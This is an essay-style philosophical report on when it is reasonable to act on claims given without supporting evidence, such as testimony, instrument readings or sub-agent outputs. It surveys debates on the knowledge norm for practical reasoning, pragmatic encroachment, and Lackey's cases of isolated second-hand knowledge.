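# Acting on Unexplained Outputs: Knowledge, Justification and Practical Reasoning

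## The question and the concepts it needs

An unexplained output is a claim or result that a person, an instrument or a computer model gives without the evidence or reasoning behind it. Much of what people act on comes in this form. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, asks when it is reasonable to believe such an output. The answer does not automatically settle when it is reasonable to act on one.

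A colleague tells a commuter that the 17:40 train is cancelled, then leaves without saying how he found out. She has to choose between walking to the station anyway and taking the slower bus. In a hospital, a laboratory analyser prints a dangerously high potassium level for a patient's blood sample and nothing else, and the doctor on duty has to decide whether to start treatment. Suppose that both outputs are true and both sources are reliable. Many philosophers would then grant that the commuter and the doctor know what they have been told. But neither has much in the way of own grounds, meaning evidence or reasons for the claim beyond the fact that a source delivered it. The question is whether they may act on what they have been told.

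The same question arises when AI systems hand work to one another. An orchestrating agent is an AI model that divides a task, calls tools or other models, and acts on what they return. A sub-agent is a model that an orchestrating agent calls to do part of the task and report back.

### What an agent may lack

Let p stand for any claim. Saying that an agent "cannot justify p from its own grounds" may mean that it cannot cite evidence for p, that it cannot explain why p is true, or that it cannot say why the source of p deserves trust. An agent can lack any one of these abilities and have the other two, though people confuse them.

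Suppose the colleague adds that the driver has fallen ill, and the commuter knows that the colleague spends his afternoons in the railway's control room. She has an explanation for the cancellation and a reason to believe him, but no evidence of it apart from his word. Now suppose that he gives no cause, but she can see from her window that the train is not at its usual platform. She has some evidence and a reason to trust him, but no explanation. The doctor can have evidence and an explanation, but no reason to trust the analyser. An electrocardiogram shows the pattern typical of high potassium, and the patient's failing kidneys would explain it, but the analyser arrived that morning from a maker she has never heard of.

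In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) considers a case in which person A has evidence for p, and person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B has not carried out the inquiry, may lack the competence to do so, cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig holds that B can still be rational in believing p on trust. Otherwise, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

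Hardwig holds that B's evidence supports only the claim that A is a competent source, not p itself. He argues that the case for p is no stronger after B finds out about A's evidence than it was before, and that a chain of appeals to authority must end with somebody who has the evidence. The first argument proves less than he wants. B's discovery adds nothing to the total stock of evidence, but it can reasonably raise B's confidence in p, and many people would call anything that does so evidence. Hardwig allows that the word is open to dispute and falls back on the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's, which is enough to distinguish the two kinds of shortfall.

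B can offer only limited reasons for trusting A. Hardwig observes that a layman can expose only the more obvious quacks, and that if he asks a second expert about the first, he then depends on the second expert as well.

It is also not obvious that a belief needs backing of this sort. In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, Alston warned philosophers not to confuse being justified in believing p with being justified in believing that one is so justified. He discusses Keith Lehrer's argument that a person who sees an object that looks red may conclude that it is red only if he also has the information that the conditions are standard and that he is a normal observer. Alston accepts that the conditions must be right, but asks why the person must also know that they are. He notes that people often don't know whether whatever produces their beliefs is reliable. If he is right, a doctor who can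 give no reason to trust the analyser lacks support for believing that her belief about the potassium is well founded, but she may still have support for the belief itself.

Alston later drew a related distinction between being justified, which is a state, and justifying a belief, which is an activity. According to UC Davis lecture notes on that paper, he concentrated on the state because people would not know very much if all knowledge required the activity. Citing, explaining and vouching are all activities, so an agent that falls silent when someone questions it may still have grounds.

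### Knowledge, justification and warrant

Knowledge requires truth. If the train is running after all, the commuter does not know that it is cancelled, however good her reasons. Truth is not enough for knowledge, since a lucky guess can be true. Justification is what makes a belief reasonable or proper to hold. Truth and justification together are not enough either, though they long seemed to be, because a justified belief can also be true by luck. Suppose the colleague misread the departure board and reported the wrong line, but the 17:40 happens to be cancelled too. The commuter's belief is true and justified, but most philosophers would deny that she knows. They call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published the first well-known ones in 1963.

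In this report, "warrant" means the epistemic support a belief has, which comes in degrees and need not be enough for knowledge. This use is common in the debate on action, but some philosophers reserve the word for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what provides justification for a belief. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the thinker. Some count as internal whatever the thinker can reach by reflection, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* calls accessibilism. Others, called mentalists, count the thinker's mental life. On both views, two people who are internally alike have justification for the same beliefs. Externalists deny this. Reliabilists, the best-known kind of externalist, hold that a belief has justification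 if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the thinker can tell that the process is reliable.

The standard case against externalism is Laurence BonJour's 1980 example of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having such a power. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expects readers to agree that Norman's belief is unjustified even though his power is reliable. Some externalists answer with cases that support the opposite verdict. Amia Srinivasan describes Nour, who leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist but cannot say what gave her that impression. The host is racist, and Nour has picked up on cues she was not conscious of. Srinivasan holds that Nour knows this and that her belief is justified. Others concede that Norman's belief is unjustified and require more than reliability,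 for instance that the belief also manifest some intellectual virtue in the thinker. Still other philosophers point to chicken-sexers, who reliably sort male from female chicks with no idea how they do it, and conclude that a person may know something without being justified in believing it.

A second argument for internalism concerns a person whom a demon deceives about everything, but whose experiences exactly match an ordinary person's. Her beliefs are unreliable, yet she seems no less justified than the ordinary person. Externalists often reply that she has an excuse for her beliefs but not a justification.

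The most relevant cases for unexplained outputs are probably ordinary ones about memory. A person reads in a reputable source that broccoli is healthy, forgets the source and keeps the belief. She still seems justified, though she has lost her original grounds. An internalist can say that her apparent memory is now her evidence. But then someone who got the same belief from a disreputable source, and has also forgotten the source, is equally justified because she has the same apparent memory. Forgetting has improved her position. A doctor who once read a validation study of the analyser and remembers nothing of it is in much the same position as the first reader, and there must be many such doctors.

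The dispute affects whether the question about action can arise in its sharpest form. On BonJour's view, nobody knows p without good reasons that are available to reflection. An agent with no evidence for p and no reason to trust its source therefore does not know p, so the question of whether its knowledge is enough for action does not arise. Externalists about knowledge can allow that such an agent knows p and then ask whether it may act on p. If the agent has reasons to trust the source, as the commuter does with her colleague from the control room, both sides can agree that it knows p, and the dispute matters much less.

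### Two accounts of testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything one person tells another, from a remark about trains to a published finding. Almost nobody denies that testimony can give knowledge. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most of the debate is about how and when it does. The two main accounts differ on what a hearer must contribute to gain knowledge this way. Both allow for defeaters, which are information or circumstances that remove the support a belief would otherwise have. If the doctor learns that red cells burst in the sample tube, which releases potassium and inflates the reading, she has a defeater for her belief in the printed number.

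Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the view to David Hume. Global reductionism requires reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. This is hard to satisfy, because checking one person's word usually means relying on another's, and few people could verify enough of history or medicine for themselves. Local reductionism requires reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, which are far easier to find when the speaker has a track record than when the speaker is a stranger. A traveller who asks a passer-by in a foreign city for directions seems justified in believing the answer, although she knows almost nothing about him. Small children also seem to learn from their parents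 long before they could have checked whether parents are reliable.

Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what she is told unless she has an undefeated reason for doubt. Some add that she must stay alert for such reasons. This view accounts for the traveller and the child, but it also seems to permit too much. In Jennifer Lackey's example, a group of aliens drops a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason either to doubt or to believe the report, and believing it looks irrational. Lackey herself defends a hybrid view, which requires that the speaker in fact be reliable but asks of the hearer only enough reason to make trust not irrational.

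Neither account requires the hearer to have independent evidence for p or to be able to explain p. They differ on whether she needs a reason to trust the source. So a demand for evidence or explanation before acting must rest on something other than the general theory of testimony, perhaps the agent's role or what is at stake.

Some philosophers hold that testimonial belief inherits its justification from the speaker. This would avoid the issue, because the speaker's evidence would also be the hearer's, even if she had never seen it. The same encyclopedia entry gives a case against this view. Two detectives investigate a theft. One has excellent evidence that Steph alone did it, the other that Seth alone did it, and each reports only that there was exactly one thief. The hearer seems clearly justified in believing them. But if she had inherited their evidence, it would conflict and would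 not support the claim. The case seems persuasive, but it also shows a drawback of hearing only the conclusions. If the hearer had the evidence in front of her, she would see that at least one detective had gone wrong.

Philosophers framed these accounts for speakers, and whether they carry over to instruments is a separate question.

### Believing, asserting and acting

A person can be criticised for a belief or an action on several grounds. *Epistemic* criticism concerns whether she knows, or has enough evidence. Moral criticism concerns what she owes to others, and prudential criticism concerns her own interests. *Meta-Ethics and Meta-Epistemology* distinguishes the epistemic standards a belief must meet to be knowledge from moral, prudential or legal justification for holding it, which does not count towards knowledge. A doctor who blurts out a grim result in a corridor may know that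 it is true, but she can still be criticised morally for how she disclosed it.

With action, it is harder to tell epistemic norms from moral or prudential ones, because a moral or prudential rule can also specify how much evidence someone needs. Simion (2018), in *No Epistemic Norm for Action*, argues that many writers have misclassified such rules. Suppose the traffic rule allows 50 km/h in town, but a driver's sister gets carsick at that speed, so the driver ought to stay below 30. That requirement is about speed, but it is not a traffic rule, because its purpose is to spare the sister. Similarly, "do not jump in the lake unless you know how to swim" mentions knowledge, but its purpose is to keep people alive. Simion sorts norms by the goals they serve, and since eating breakfast or buying chocolate has no characteristic epistemic goal, she concludes that no epistemic norm governs action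 in general. She does think that epistemic norms govern assertion, which serves to pass on knowledge, and plausibly also practical reasoning, which aims at knowledge of what one ought to do.

Simion's opponents speak of what is epistemically appropriate to act on, and we can follow their usage without deciding who is right. The substantive question is whether the agent is in a good enough epistemic position for the choice it faces. Simion's point matters more for how we treat the evidence, since an intuition that someone should not have acted does not yet show that their epistemic position was inadequate.

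Acting on p here means treating the proposition p as a reason when deciding what to do. A commuter who takes the bus because the train is cancelled acts on that proposition. If she takes it because the train *might* be cancelled and the bus is nearly as quick, she acts on a weaker one. "Reason" can mean either a fact that favours an act or the consideration for which the agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) discusses Judith Thomson's example in which flipping a light switch will, by an unforeseeable coincidence, badly burn a neighbour. The danger seems to count against flipping the switch, yet many people find it hard to accept that someone unaware of it ought not to flip it. Some philosophers conclude that a fact affects what an agent ought to do only if it lies within her perspective, though they differ on whether she must know it, be able to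 know it or reasonably believe it.

A person can assert p without believing it, or believe p without acting on it. In another of Lackey's examples, a creationist teacher tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it, but her pupils may well come to know it. The doctor may believe the printed potassium level and still repeat the test before she treats the patient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* accordingly treats belief, assertion and action separately, with knowledge as a candidate standard for each. The standards might differ. Mikkel Gerken has proposed that, for a central type of assertion, the speaker must be able to articulate reasons for what she says. A person could fail that test and still have enough support to act.

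Gerken's *Same, Same But Different* describes a disagreement about how the standards for assertion and practical reasoning are related. Jessica Brown argues that they are distinct, while Martin Montminy argues that a single norm must govern both. The disagreement affects how examples can be used. In Lackey's best-known case, an oncologist gives a patient a diagnosis based only on a colleague's word. This case is about assertion, so it takes a further argument to get from what the oncologist may tell her patient to what she may prescribe.

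## The view that knowing is enough to act

The simplest answer for the commuter and the doctor is that they may act on a report if it gives them knowledge. If the commuter knows that the 17:40 is cancelled, she can plan her evening around that, even though she has no idea how her colleague found out. Hawthorne and Stanley gave this view its best-known form in *Knowledge and Action* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2008). They were arguing against a standard picture of rational choice, on which a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Expected utility depends only on how much she values the possible outcomes and how confident she is of each. Knowledge has no role in this picture, since it is neither necessary nor sufficient for being confident enough to act.

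### From everyday criticism to a principle

Hawthorne and Stanley begin with how people criticise one another. In their example, Hannah and Sarah are looking for a restaurant that will not hold their table for long. Instead of asking the way, Hannah follows a hunch down a street on the left, which turns out to be wrong. Sarah would naturally complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, because she didn't know the restaurant was there.

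Someone who acts without knowing can be at fault even if they turn out to be right. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe looks negligent, even if he is very confident that it is safe and he is right. A prison guard has orders to shoot a prisoner if and only if the prisoner is trying to escape. If he shoots on a baseless hunch, he is at fault even if the hunch is correct.

In these cases the agent may also have had poor evidence, so a critic could say that the problem was a lack of justification. The lottery example is harder to explain that way. A man holds a one-dollar ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000, and someone offers him a cent for it. He reasons that he will lose, that the ticket will bring him nothing, and that a cent is better than nothing, so he ought to sell. This reasoning is absurd, although his premise that he will lose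 is almost certainly true. Hawthorne and Stanley argue that he is not entitled to use that premise because he does not know it.

From such cases they draw the *Action-Knowledge Principle*: treat p as a reason for acting only if you know p. This principle makes knowledge necessary for acting on p. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who defend knowledge norms typically argue for such a requirement, and only some add that knowledge is also sufficient.

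Hawthorne and Stanley add a sufficiency claim but limit it to p-dependent choices, in which the best option if p is true differs from the best option if p is false. They restrict it because a person may know the height of Mont Blanc, but it would be odd for her to treat that as a reason for taking the bus. The commuter's choice is p-dependent, because the bus is best if the train is cancelled and the walk to the station is best if the train is running. If the bus were quicker either way, the choice would not depend on the cancellation. The necessity and sufficiency claims together make up the *Reason-Knowledge Principle*: where a choice is p-dependent, it is appropriate to treat p as a reason for acting if and only if one knows p. Many philosophers call this the knowledge norm of practical reasoning.

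"Appropriate" here means permissible. Hawthorne and Stanley think that requiring people to use everything relevant they know each time they act would ask too much. Mueller (2021) explains in *The knowledge norm of apt practical reasoning* that this permission means nobody can criticise an agent who knows p for reasoning from it on the ground that her epistemic relation to p was too weak.

They also hold that someone can break the norm without deserving blame. Suppose the commuter's colleague misread the board, but she has every reason to think she knows about the cancellation. She breaks the norm when she acts on his word, but she has a good excuse. Many critics think she does nothing that needs an excuse.

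Almost all of the everyday cases concern people who lack knowledge, so they support the necessity claim more than the sufficiency claim. The guard is a partial exception, because Hawthorne and Stanley add that he is also accountable if he knows that the prisoner is escaping and does not shoot. Otherwise, Hawthorne and Stanley mostly rely on the intuitive appeal of the sufficiency claim.

### Fantl and McGrath's principle

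Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath offer further support for this view. Their *Knowledge-Action Principle*, in the form Hawthorne and Stanley discuss, is that if you know p, it shouldn't be a problem to act as if p. In *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, Fantl and McGrath state it as a condition on knowledge, on which a person knows p only if it is rational for her to act as if p, meaning to do whatever would be rational assuming p. They observe that people cite knowledge to defend what they do. Someone who drives home on the night before Thanksgiving without stopping for yams might tell a spouse, "I know we have them at home." That would be a poor defence unless knowing made it rational to act as if the yams were there.

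Fantl and McGrath also have an argument that depends less on how people talk. Suppose the doctor knows that her patient's potassium is dangerously high and that, if it is, immediate treatment is the best thing she can do. She can then deduce, and so come to know, that immediate treatment is best. And if she knows that, it seems rational for her to treat the patient immediately. Anyone who thinks she ought to repeat the test first has to reject one of these steps. The last looks the most vulnerable, since the act with the best consequences can still be a bad gamble for someone whose evidence leaves room for error. Fantl and McGrath devote much of their paper to defending that step.

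Hawthorne and Stanley accept the Knowledge-Action Principle but think it incomplete. Suppose someone offers five dollars for a lottery ticket with an expected return of two dollars. The holder ought to sell, but he should not reason that the ticket will lose. The principle cannot explain what is wrong with that reasoning, because it covers only what people may do with what they know.

Hawthorne and Stanley also object to the explanation they find in Fantl and McGrath's framework. When the buyer offers only a cent, both sides agree that the holder does not know he will lose and that he should not sell. Hawthorne and Stanley take Fantl and McGrath to hold that he fails to know *because* it would be irrational to act on the belief that he will lose. They think this is backwards, and that it is irrational for him to sell on the basis of that belief because he does not know he will lose.

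In a further objection, Hawthorne and Stanley argue that Fantl and McGrath's framework conflicts with multi-premise closure. This is the plausible rule that a person who knows two things can come to know their conjunction by deducing it. In their example, an agent chooses between A, which may bring fines, and B, which cannot. A costs her £10 if law x is in force and another £10 if law y is. She is 0.9 confident that x is in force, 0.9 confident that y is, and 0.8 confident that both are. Hawthorne and Stanley do not give A a value, and they call the risk of two fines low, which is hard to reconcile with 0.8. But the example works if A is worth £19 more to her than B before any fines.

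| What she supposes | Expected fines from A | A's advantage over B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | £18.00 | £1.00 |
| Law x is in force | £18.89 | £0.11 |
| Law y is in force | £18.89 | £0.11 |
| Both laws are in force | £20.00 | −£1.00 |

If she supposes that x is in force, she expects to pay £18.89: £10 for certain, plus a further £10 with a probability of 0.8 divided by 0.9. She still prefers A, so her uncertainty about x makes no difference to her choice. The same holds for y. If a confidence of 0.8 is enough for belief and nothing else stands in the way, Fantl and McGrath's framework therefore allows that she knows each law to be in force. But she reverses her preference if she supposes that both are in force, so she does not know the conjunction, although she deduced it from two things she knows. Many epistemologists would accept this result, because small risks of error add up,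 and Hawthorne and Stanley direct the objection only at those who want to keep the rule. The disagreement matters to anyone who combines several reports.

### Knowledge and probability 1

Hawthorne and Stanley avoid the difficulty by holding that whatever an agent knows has probability 1 for her. They mean epistemic probability, which measures how likely a claim is given everything the agent knows and may differ from how sure she feels. If law x and law y each have probability 1, so does their conjunction. The Knowledge-Action Principle also follows, because supposing p cannot change the preferences of someone for whom p already has probability 1.

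This also explains the lottery case. The ticket has a one in 10,000 chance of winning $5,000, so it is worth 50 cents on average. A cent would be a good price only if the chance were below one in 500,000. Someone who has heard the results can be in a position to sell at that price, but not someone who has only counted the tickets.

A person may know something and still worry about it. Hawthorne and Stanley describe a man who knows that he turned off the coffee pot but feels anxious after leaving the house. They are inclined to think that he should not go back and check, though they would excuse him if he did.

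People often have to act without knowing the relevant facts, and the Reason-Knowledge Principle allows them to. Suppose a driver comes to a fork, cannot call anyone or look at a map, and has a probability of 0.7 that the restaurant is on the left. It is rational for her to turn left, but according to Hawthorne and Stanley, her reason should not be that the restaurant is on the left. She may reason from the claim that it is *probably* on the left, provided she knows that. Or she may reason from whatever makes it probable, such as the fact that three of the five people she asked pointed that way. An animal or small child with no concept of probability could use the second kind of reason.

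The weaker premise often supports a different act. Someone who believes it is likely to rain takes an umbrella on her walk, but she would stay at home if she believed it *would* rain. Similarly, a doctor who does not know that a patient's potassium is high may still know that the analyser printed a high figure and that such machines are seldom wrong. That may justify repeating the test and monitoring the patient's heart in the meantime, without justifying a risky treatment.

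### What the norm allows an agent to do with a bare report

The sufficiency claim implies that if an unexplained output gives an agent knowledge, the agent needs nothing more to be entitled to reason from that knowledge. The commuter who knows only from her colleague that the train is cancelled is as entitled to reason from that fact as the controller who cancelled it. Evidence, an explanation or reasons to trust the source matter only if the agent needs them in order to know.

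Hawthorne and Stanley's restaurant case fits this consequence well, though they do not draw it themselves. Hannah's mistake was to follow a hunch instead of asking someone for directions. Presumably a stranger who pointed down the right street would have given her enough to act on, even if he gave no reasons and she could give none for trusting him.

The permission concerns only the agent's epistemic position, so a doctor who knows the diagnosis might still need the patient's consent before treating it. It also does not settle which reports give knowledge. If BonJour is right, the permission does not cover a hearer who has no reason to trust her source, and she has to rely instead on the fact that the source made the report.

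### Brown's surgeon

Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, argues that knowing something is sometimes not enough to justify acting on it. People often cite knowledge to defend what they do, but she points out that knowledge can be a good defence in many situations without being one in all of them. Similarly, someone may defend giving Alison the largest portion of stew by saying that Alison is training for a marathon, but this would not be a good defence if somebody else at the table were starving. Parents also criticise a teenager who stays late at a party by saying that she wasn't *certain* there would be a bus, and knowledge is usually thought not to require certainty.

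Brown then argues that two people can know the same thing while one has stronger grounds for it. For example, two friends can both know that a film starts at seven when one has only read the listings and the other has also telephoned the cinema. If so, some choices may call for the stronger grounds.

In Brown's best-known case, a student shadowing a surgeon watches her examine a patient with a diseased left kidney and decide to remove it that afternoon. Later he sees the patient anaesthetised on the operating table while the surgeon reads the notes. He asks a nurse whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. The nurse replies that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate before checking the records, because removing the wrong one would be terrible. Brown holds that the surgeon knows the left kidney is diseased but should not yet reason from that to removing it.

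The surgeon has grounds of her own, since she examined the patient and could presumably explain the diagnosis. She needs protection against a slip of memory, and a single word in the notes would provide it. So the case is evidence that high stakes can call for more than knowledge, but it gives no special reason to distrust knowledge that comes from someone else's word. Jennifer Lackey's counterexamples are meant to give such a reason.

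One reply to Brown is that any standard will fail if the stakes are high enough. Even if the surgeon had to know that she knew, we could imagine an operation so dangerous that this was not enough. Brown answers that this is a problem only for someone who thinks one standard is enough in every situation. On her view, the standard varies, and an agent sometimes needs less than knowledge, sometimes only knowledge, and sometimes more.

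### Having a reason and having enough reason

A different reply grants that the surgeon should check but denies that this counts against the knowledge norm. Logins, in *Knowledge, Practice, and Merit*, credits it to Jonathan Jenkins Ichikawa (2012). Ichikawa observes that the norm concerns which propositions an agent may hold as reasons, not which reasons are sufficient for which acts. In his terms, p "rationalizes" an act if p, held as a reason, would be a sufficient reason for doing it. The surgeon is then permitted to treat the fact that the left kidney is diseased as a reason, but this fact might not rationalize operating before she has looked at the notes. Logins suggests that she needs a further reason, such as that someone has checked the patient's data just before the operation.

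The distinction is sound, and an opponent needs to rule out this reading of the case. But the reply fits poorly with the rest of Hawthorne and Stanley's theory. On that theory, if the surgeon knows that the left kidney is diseased, the claim has probability 1 for her. There is then no chance, on her epistemic probabilities, that she will remove the wrong kidney, so reading the notes will only delay the operation. To explain why she should check, a defender has to let her take account of the possibility that she is wrong about something she knows, which the assignment of probability 1 does not allow.

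The reply also makes the norm less useful to someone with an unexplained output. The doctor who knows the potassium level from the printout may count it as a reason for treatment, but the norm no longer settles her original question of whether it is reason enough without a second test.

Brown's betting examples are harder to answer in this way. Liz knows that she was born in England. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins £1 if she was and loses her home if she was not. If she may rely on the fact that she was born in England, she can conclude that the bet will win her £1 at no risk. Yet it seems irrational for her to accept.

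### Whether high stakes remove knowledge

Hawthorne and Stanley anticipated this problem. They give whatever a person knows probability 1, which seems to commit them to saying that she should accept a bet of any size on it. One of their answers is that knowledge depends on the stakes. Liz knows where she was born when the stakes are low, but she stops knowing when someone asks her to bet her home on it. The claim about her birthplace then no longer has probability 1, so their view no longer implies that she should take the bet. Philosophers call the general idea pragmatic encroachment, and one form of it is the subject-sensitive invariantism in Brown's title.

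The sufficiency claim quickly leads to the idea that stakes can remove knowledge. Weinshtock Saadon, in *Knowledge and Action: What Depends on What?*, illustrates the argument with a bet. You know that you had pancakes this morning. Someone then offers you a dollar if you did, but will have your family executed if you did not. Acting on your belief is no longer rational, so by the sufficiency claim you no longer know that you had pancakes. Your evidence has not changed, so the stakes must have removed your knowledge. To avoid this conclusion, you would have to say that you never knew what you had for breakfast, that you should take the bet, or that knowing is not always enough to act. The first option would also imply that people do not know nearly everything they think they know.

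Fantl and McGrath (2014), in *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know*, accept the conclusion and illustrate it with what is in effect an unexplained output. A visitor to a nautical museum reads on a placard that an old three-masted ship is still seaworthy. Nothing depends on it for her, and she comes to know that the ship is seaworthy. A shipowner who is about to send hundreds of emigrants to sea has only the same evidence. A placard is not enough to justify the voyage, so on their view he does not know that the ship is seaworthy, even if it is true and he believes it.

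Fantl and McGrath admit that this is counterintuitive. People ordinarily think that someone loses knowledge by forgetting something or learning something new, not because a mistake would now do more harm. On their view, a clerk who files a patient's potassium result may know what it is, while the doctor who read the same printout and has to treat the patient does not.

Brown has two further objections. The first is that Hawthorne and Stanley have both used the link between knowledge and action to argue that stakes affect knowledge, so she thinks they cannot then use the effect of stakes to defend the link. This applies only to people who argue that way, and she allows that someone might defend the two claims together as the best explanation of the cases. The second is that the stakes view does not help with bets that have low stakes and lopsided odds. Suppose Liz would win a million millionths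 of a penny if she was born in England and lose £3 if she was not. The bet still seems foolish, but £3 is too little to stop her from knowing where she was born. Hawthorne and Stanley concede that anyone who defends the link by appealing only to stakes has to say that she ought to take the bet.

Another answer they give is that someone who accepts a bet like this when she knows will also accept it when she merely seems to know, which may be a flaw in her character even if her present choice is right. People then mistake their disapproval of her character for disapproval of her choice. Brown replies that the two parts of this explanation are in tension. If Liz could easily be wrong about her birthplace, she does not know it. If she could not easily be wrong, her habit will rarely cost her anything, and then only £3. Weinshtock Saadon adds that the same explanation would weaken the case for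 the necessity claim, because someone could equally say that the lottery player was right to sell for a cent and merely showed bad character.

Brown's view and the stakes view would probably both lead the doctor to repeat the test. On Brown's view, she knows the potassium level but needs more than knowledge before she starts a dangerous treatment. On the stakes view, the danger means that she does not know it yet. The stakes view preserves the sufficiency claim, but the bare report no longer gives her knowledge exactly when permission to act would be most useful.

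### Whether knowledge can be both necessary and sufficient

Weinshtock Saadon argues that nobody should accept both halves of the knowledge norm, because they support opposite explanations of the same case. Hannah drives past her bank on a Friday, sees long queues, and thinks of depositing her pay cheque the next day. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, and it will be open this Saturday too. In one version of the case, the timing hardly matters. In the other, she faces an enormous fine if the deposit is late. Defenders of the norm typically hold that in the second version she does not know that the bank will be open, and that it is not rational for her to rely on its being open. One half of the norm suggests that she lacks knowledge because relying on the claim is irrational, and the other suggests that relying on it is irrational because she lacks knowledge.

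The necessity claim supports the second answer. The main evidence for the claim is that people criticise an act by saying that the agent shouldn't have done it *because* she didn't know. This evidence would be much weaker if her ignorance did not explain what was wrong with the act.

The sufficiency claim supports the first answer. As the breakfast example showed, it leads to the conclusion that stakes affect knowledge, and it would be very strange if a fine could remove Hannah's knowledge directly. The obvious explanation is that she does not know the bank is open because the fine makes it irrational for her to rely on that. But if her lack of knowledge explains the irrationality, the irrationality cannot also explain her lack of knowledge. Weinshtock Saadon concludes that knowledge might be necessary for rational action or sufficient for it, but not both.

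He considers whether the fine might explain both facts separately, with neither explaining the other. He replies that each half of the norm gives strong reason to think that one fact explains the other. He also considers whether high stakes could remove knowledge by making people lose their belief. But Hannah might still believe that the bank will be open, and even drive home because of that belief. In that case, the sufficiency claim still implies that she does not know, but her state of mind no longer explains why.

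His argument depends on the step from the sufficiency claim to the view that stakes affect knowledge. Ichikawa's weaker norm blocks that step. If knowing that you had pancakes only allows you to treat that fact as a reason, it can remain a reason when you are offered the terrible bet without being a sufficient reason to accept. The argument is a greater problem for Hawthorne and Stanley, who insist that lack of knowledge explains why an act is irrational and so cannot use the irrationality to explain how high stakes remove knowledge. Fantl and McGrath answered their criticism in 2009 by saying they were neutral about the order of explanation, but Weinshtock Saadon points to later work in which McGrath describes stakes as affecting knowledge by affecting whether a proposition is worthy to be a reason.

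Fantl and McGrath can take that position because they do not hold that knowledge is necessary for acting. It preserves the claim that knowing is enough to act, the half of the norm that matters most for unexplained outputs, but makes that claim hard to use. If the doctor knows the potassium level partly because it is rational for her to act on it, she cannot first establish that she knows and then infer that she may act. She has to consider the analyser's record and how harmful a mistake would be to decide whether to rely on the printout, and only then can she tell whether she knew.

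## The view that some agents need grounds of their own

Brown's surgeon had examined her patient and only needed to guard against a slip of memory. Jennifer Lackey considers people who are unlikely to be wrong but have only someone else's word to go on. She thinks some of them know that p and still ought not to assert it or act on it, because they have the wrong kind of support for it.

Lackey argues for this view in separate papers on action and assertion. In *Acting on Knowledge* (2010), she rejects the sufficiency claim for action. According to Jie Gao's summary for the Diversity Reading List, the paper presents various kinds of cases in which someone clearly knows p, but it is not epistemically appropriate for her to use p in practical reasoning. In *Assertion and Isolated Second-Hand Knowledge* (2011), Lackey argues that someone can know p without being in a proper epistemic position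 to assert it. Her best-known cases come from the 2011 paper, so it is easiest to start with assertion and then ask what carries over to action.

### The oncologist, the NASA manager and the letter-writer

Matilda has diagnosed and treated cancer for fifteen years and works at a teaching hospital. She orders an ultrasound and an MRI scan for Derek, who has severe abdominal pain. The results arrive on her day off, and Nancy reviews them. They have only a moment to talk before Derek's appointment, so Nancy tells Matilda that Derek has pancreatic cancer without describing the results or giving her reasons. The diagnosis is correct. Relying only on Nancy's word, Matilda tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer.

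*Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (Bird and Hills 2024) quotes another case in full. John Smith is a NASA manager whose job includes monitoring the space shuttle. A committee of the House of Representatives calls him as an expert witness on the Challenger disaster. Because of personal problems, he neglected his work before and after the accident. On the morning of the hearing, a reliable co-worker tells him only that the failure of an O-ring seal at liftoff caused the disaster. Smith repeats this to the committee as a flat statement of fact.

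Lackey thinks that Matilda and Smith both speak improperly. If Derek asks how large the tumour is, or why Matilda thinks it is pancreatic cancer, she can only answer that someone told her so. *Knowledge and Assertion* (Anderson, 2020) quotes a passage in which Lackey suggests that a patient in Derek's position could fairly feel "epistemically cheated". Lackey thinks the committee could feel the same about Smith.

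Readers may be reacting to Smith's neglect of his job. Matilda only took a day off, but she gives a patient terrible news, and readers may think mainly about how he should hear it. *Norms of Assertion* (Carter and Gordon 2011) discusses another of Lackey's examples, which avoids both problems. Josie is writing a letter of recommendation for a philosophy student, Mitchell, and says that he has very polished writing skills. She knows this from a trustworthy colleague, but she has taught Mitchell for only a few weeks and has never read anything he has written. Most readers would probably still say that she should have left the sentence out.

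### Isolated second-hand knowledge

Lackey says these speakers have isolated second-hand knowledge. It is second-hand because it rests solely on another person's testimony, and isolated because they know little or nothing else that bears on the matter. Matilda knows a great deal about cancer in general and has heard about Derek's pain, but Lackey still considers her knowledge isolated.

Matilda could have avoided the problem by looking at the scans, which would have made her knowledge partly first-hand, or by having Nancy talk her through the results. In the second case, her knowledge would still be second-hand but no longer isolated. Benton's *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge* reports that Lackey calls this "second-hand expertise". So an agent can get grounds of its own from somebody else. If Nancy says that the scan shows a mass in the pancreas, Matilda has evidence for the diagnosis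 beyond the fact that Nancy made it, though she still has to trust Nancy's description.

What counts as isolated is less clear. Benton imagines that three more oncologists review Derek's results independently and tell Matilda only that they too conclude he has cancer. She now knows that four specialists agree, which is relevant, so perhaps her knowledge is no longer isolated. But she can't answer Derek's questions any better than before, and Lackey's complaint seems to apply just as much. The definition would fit the complaint better if it counted only what Matilda knows about the evidence for p, and not further reports that p is true.

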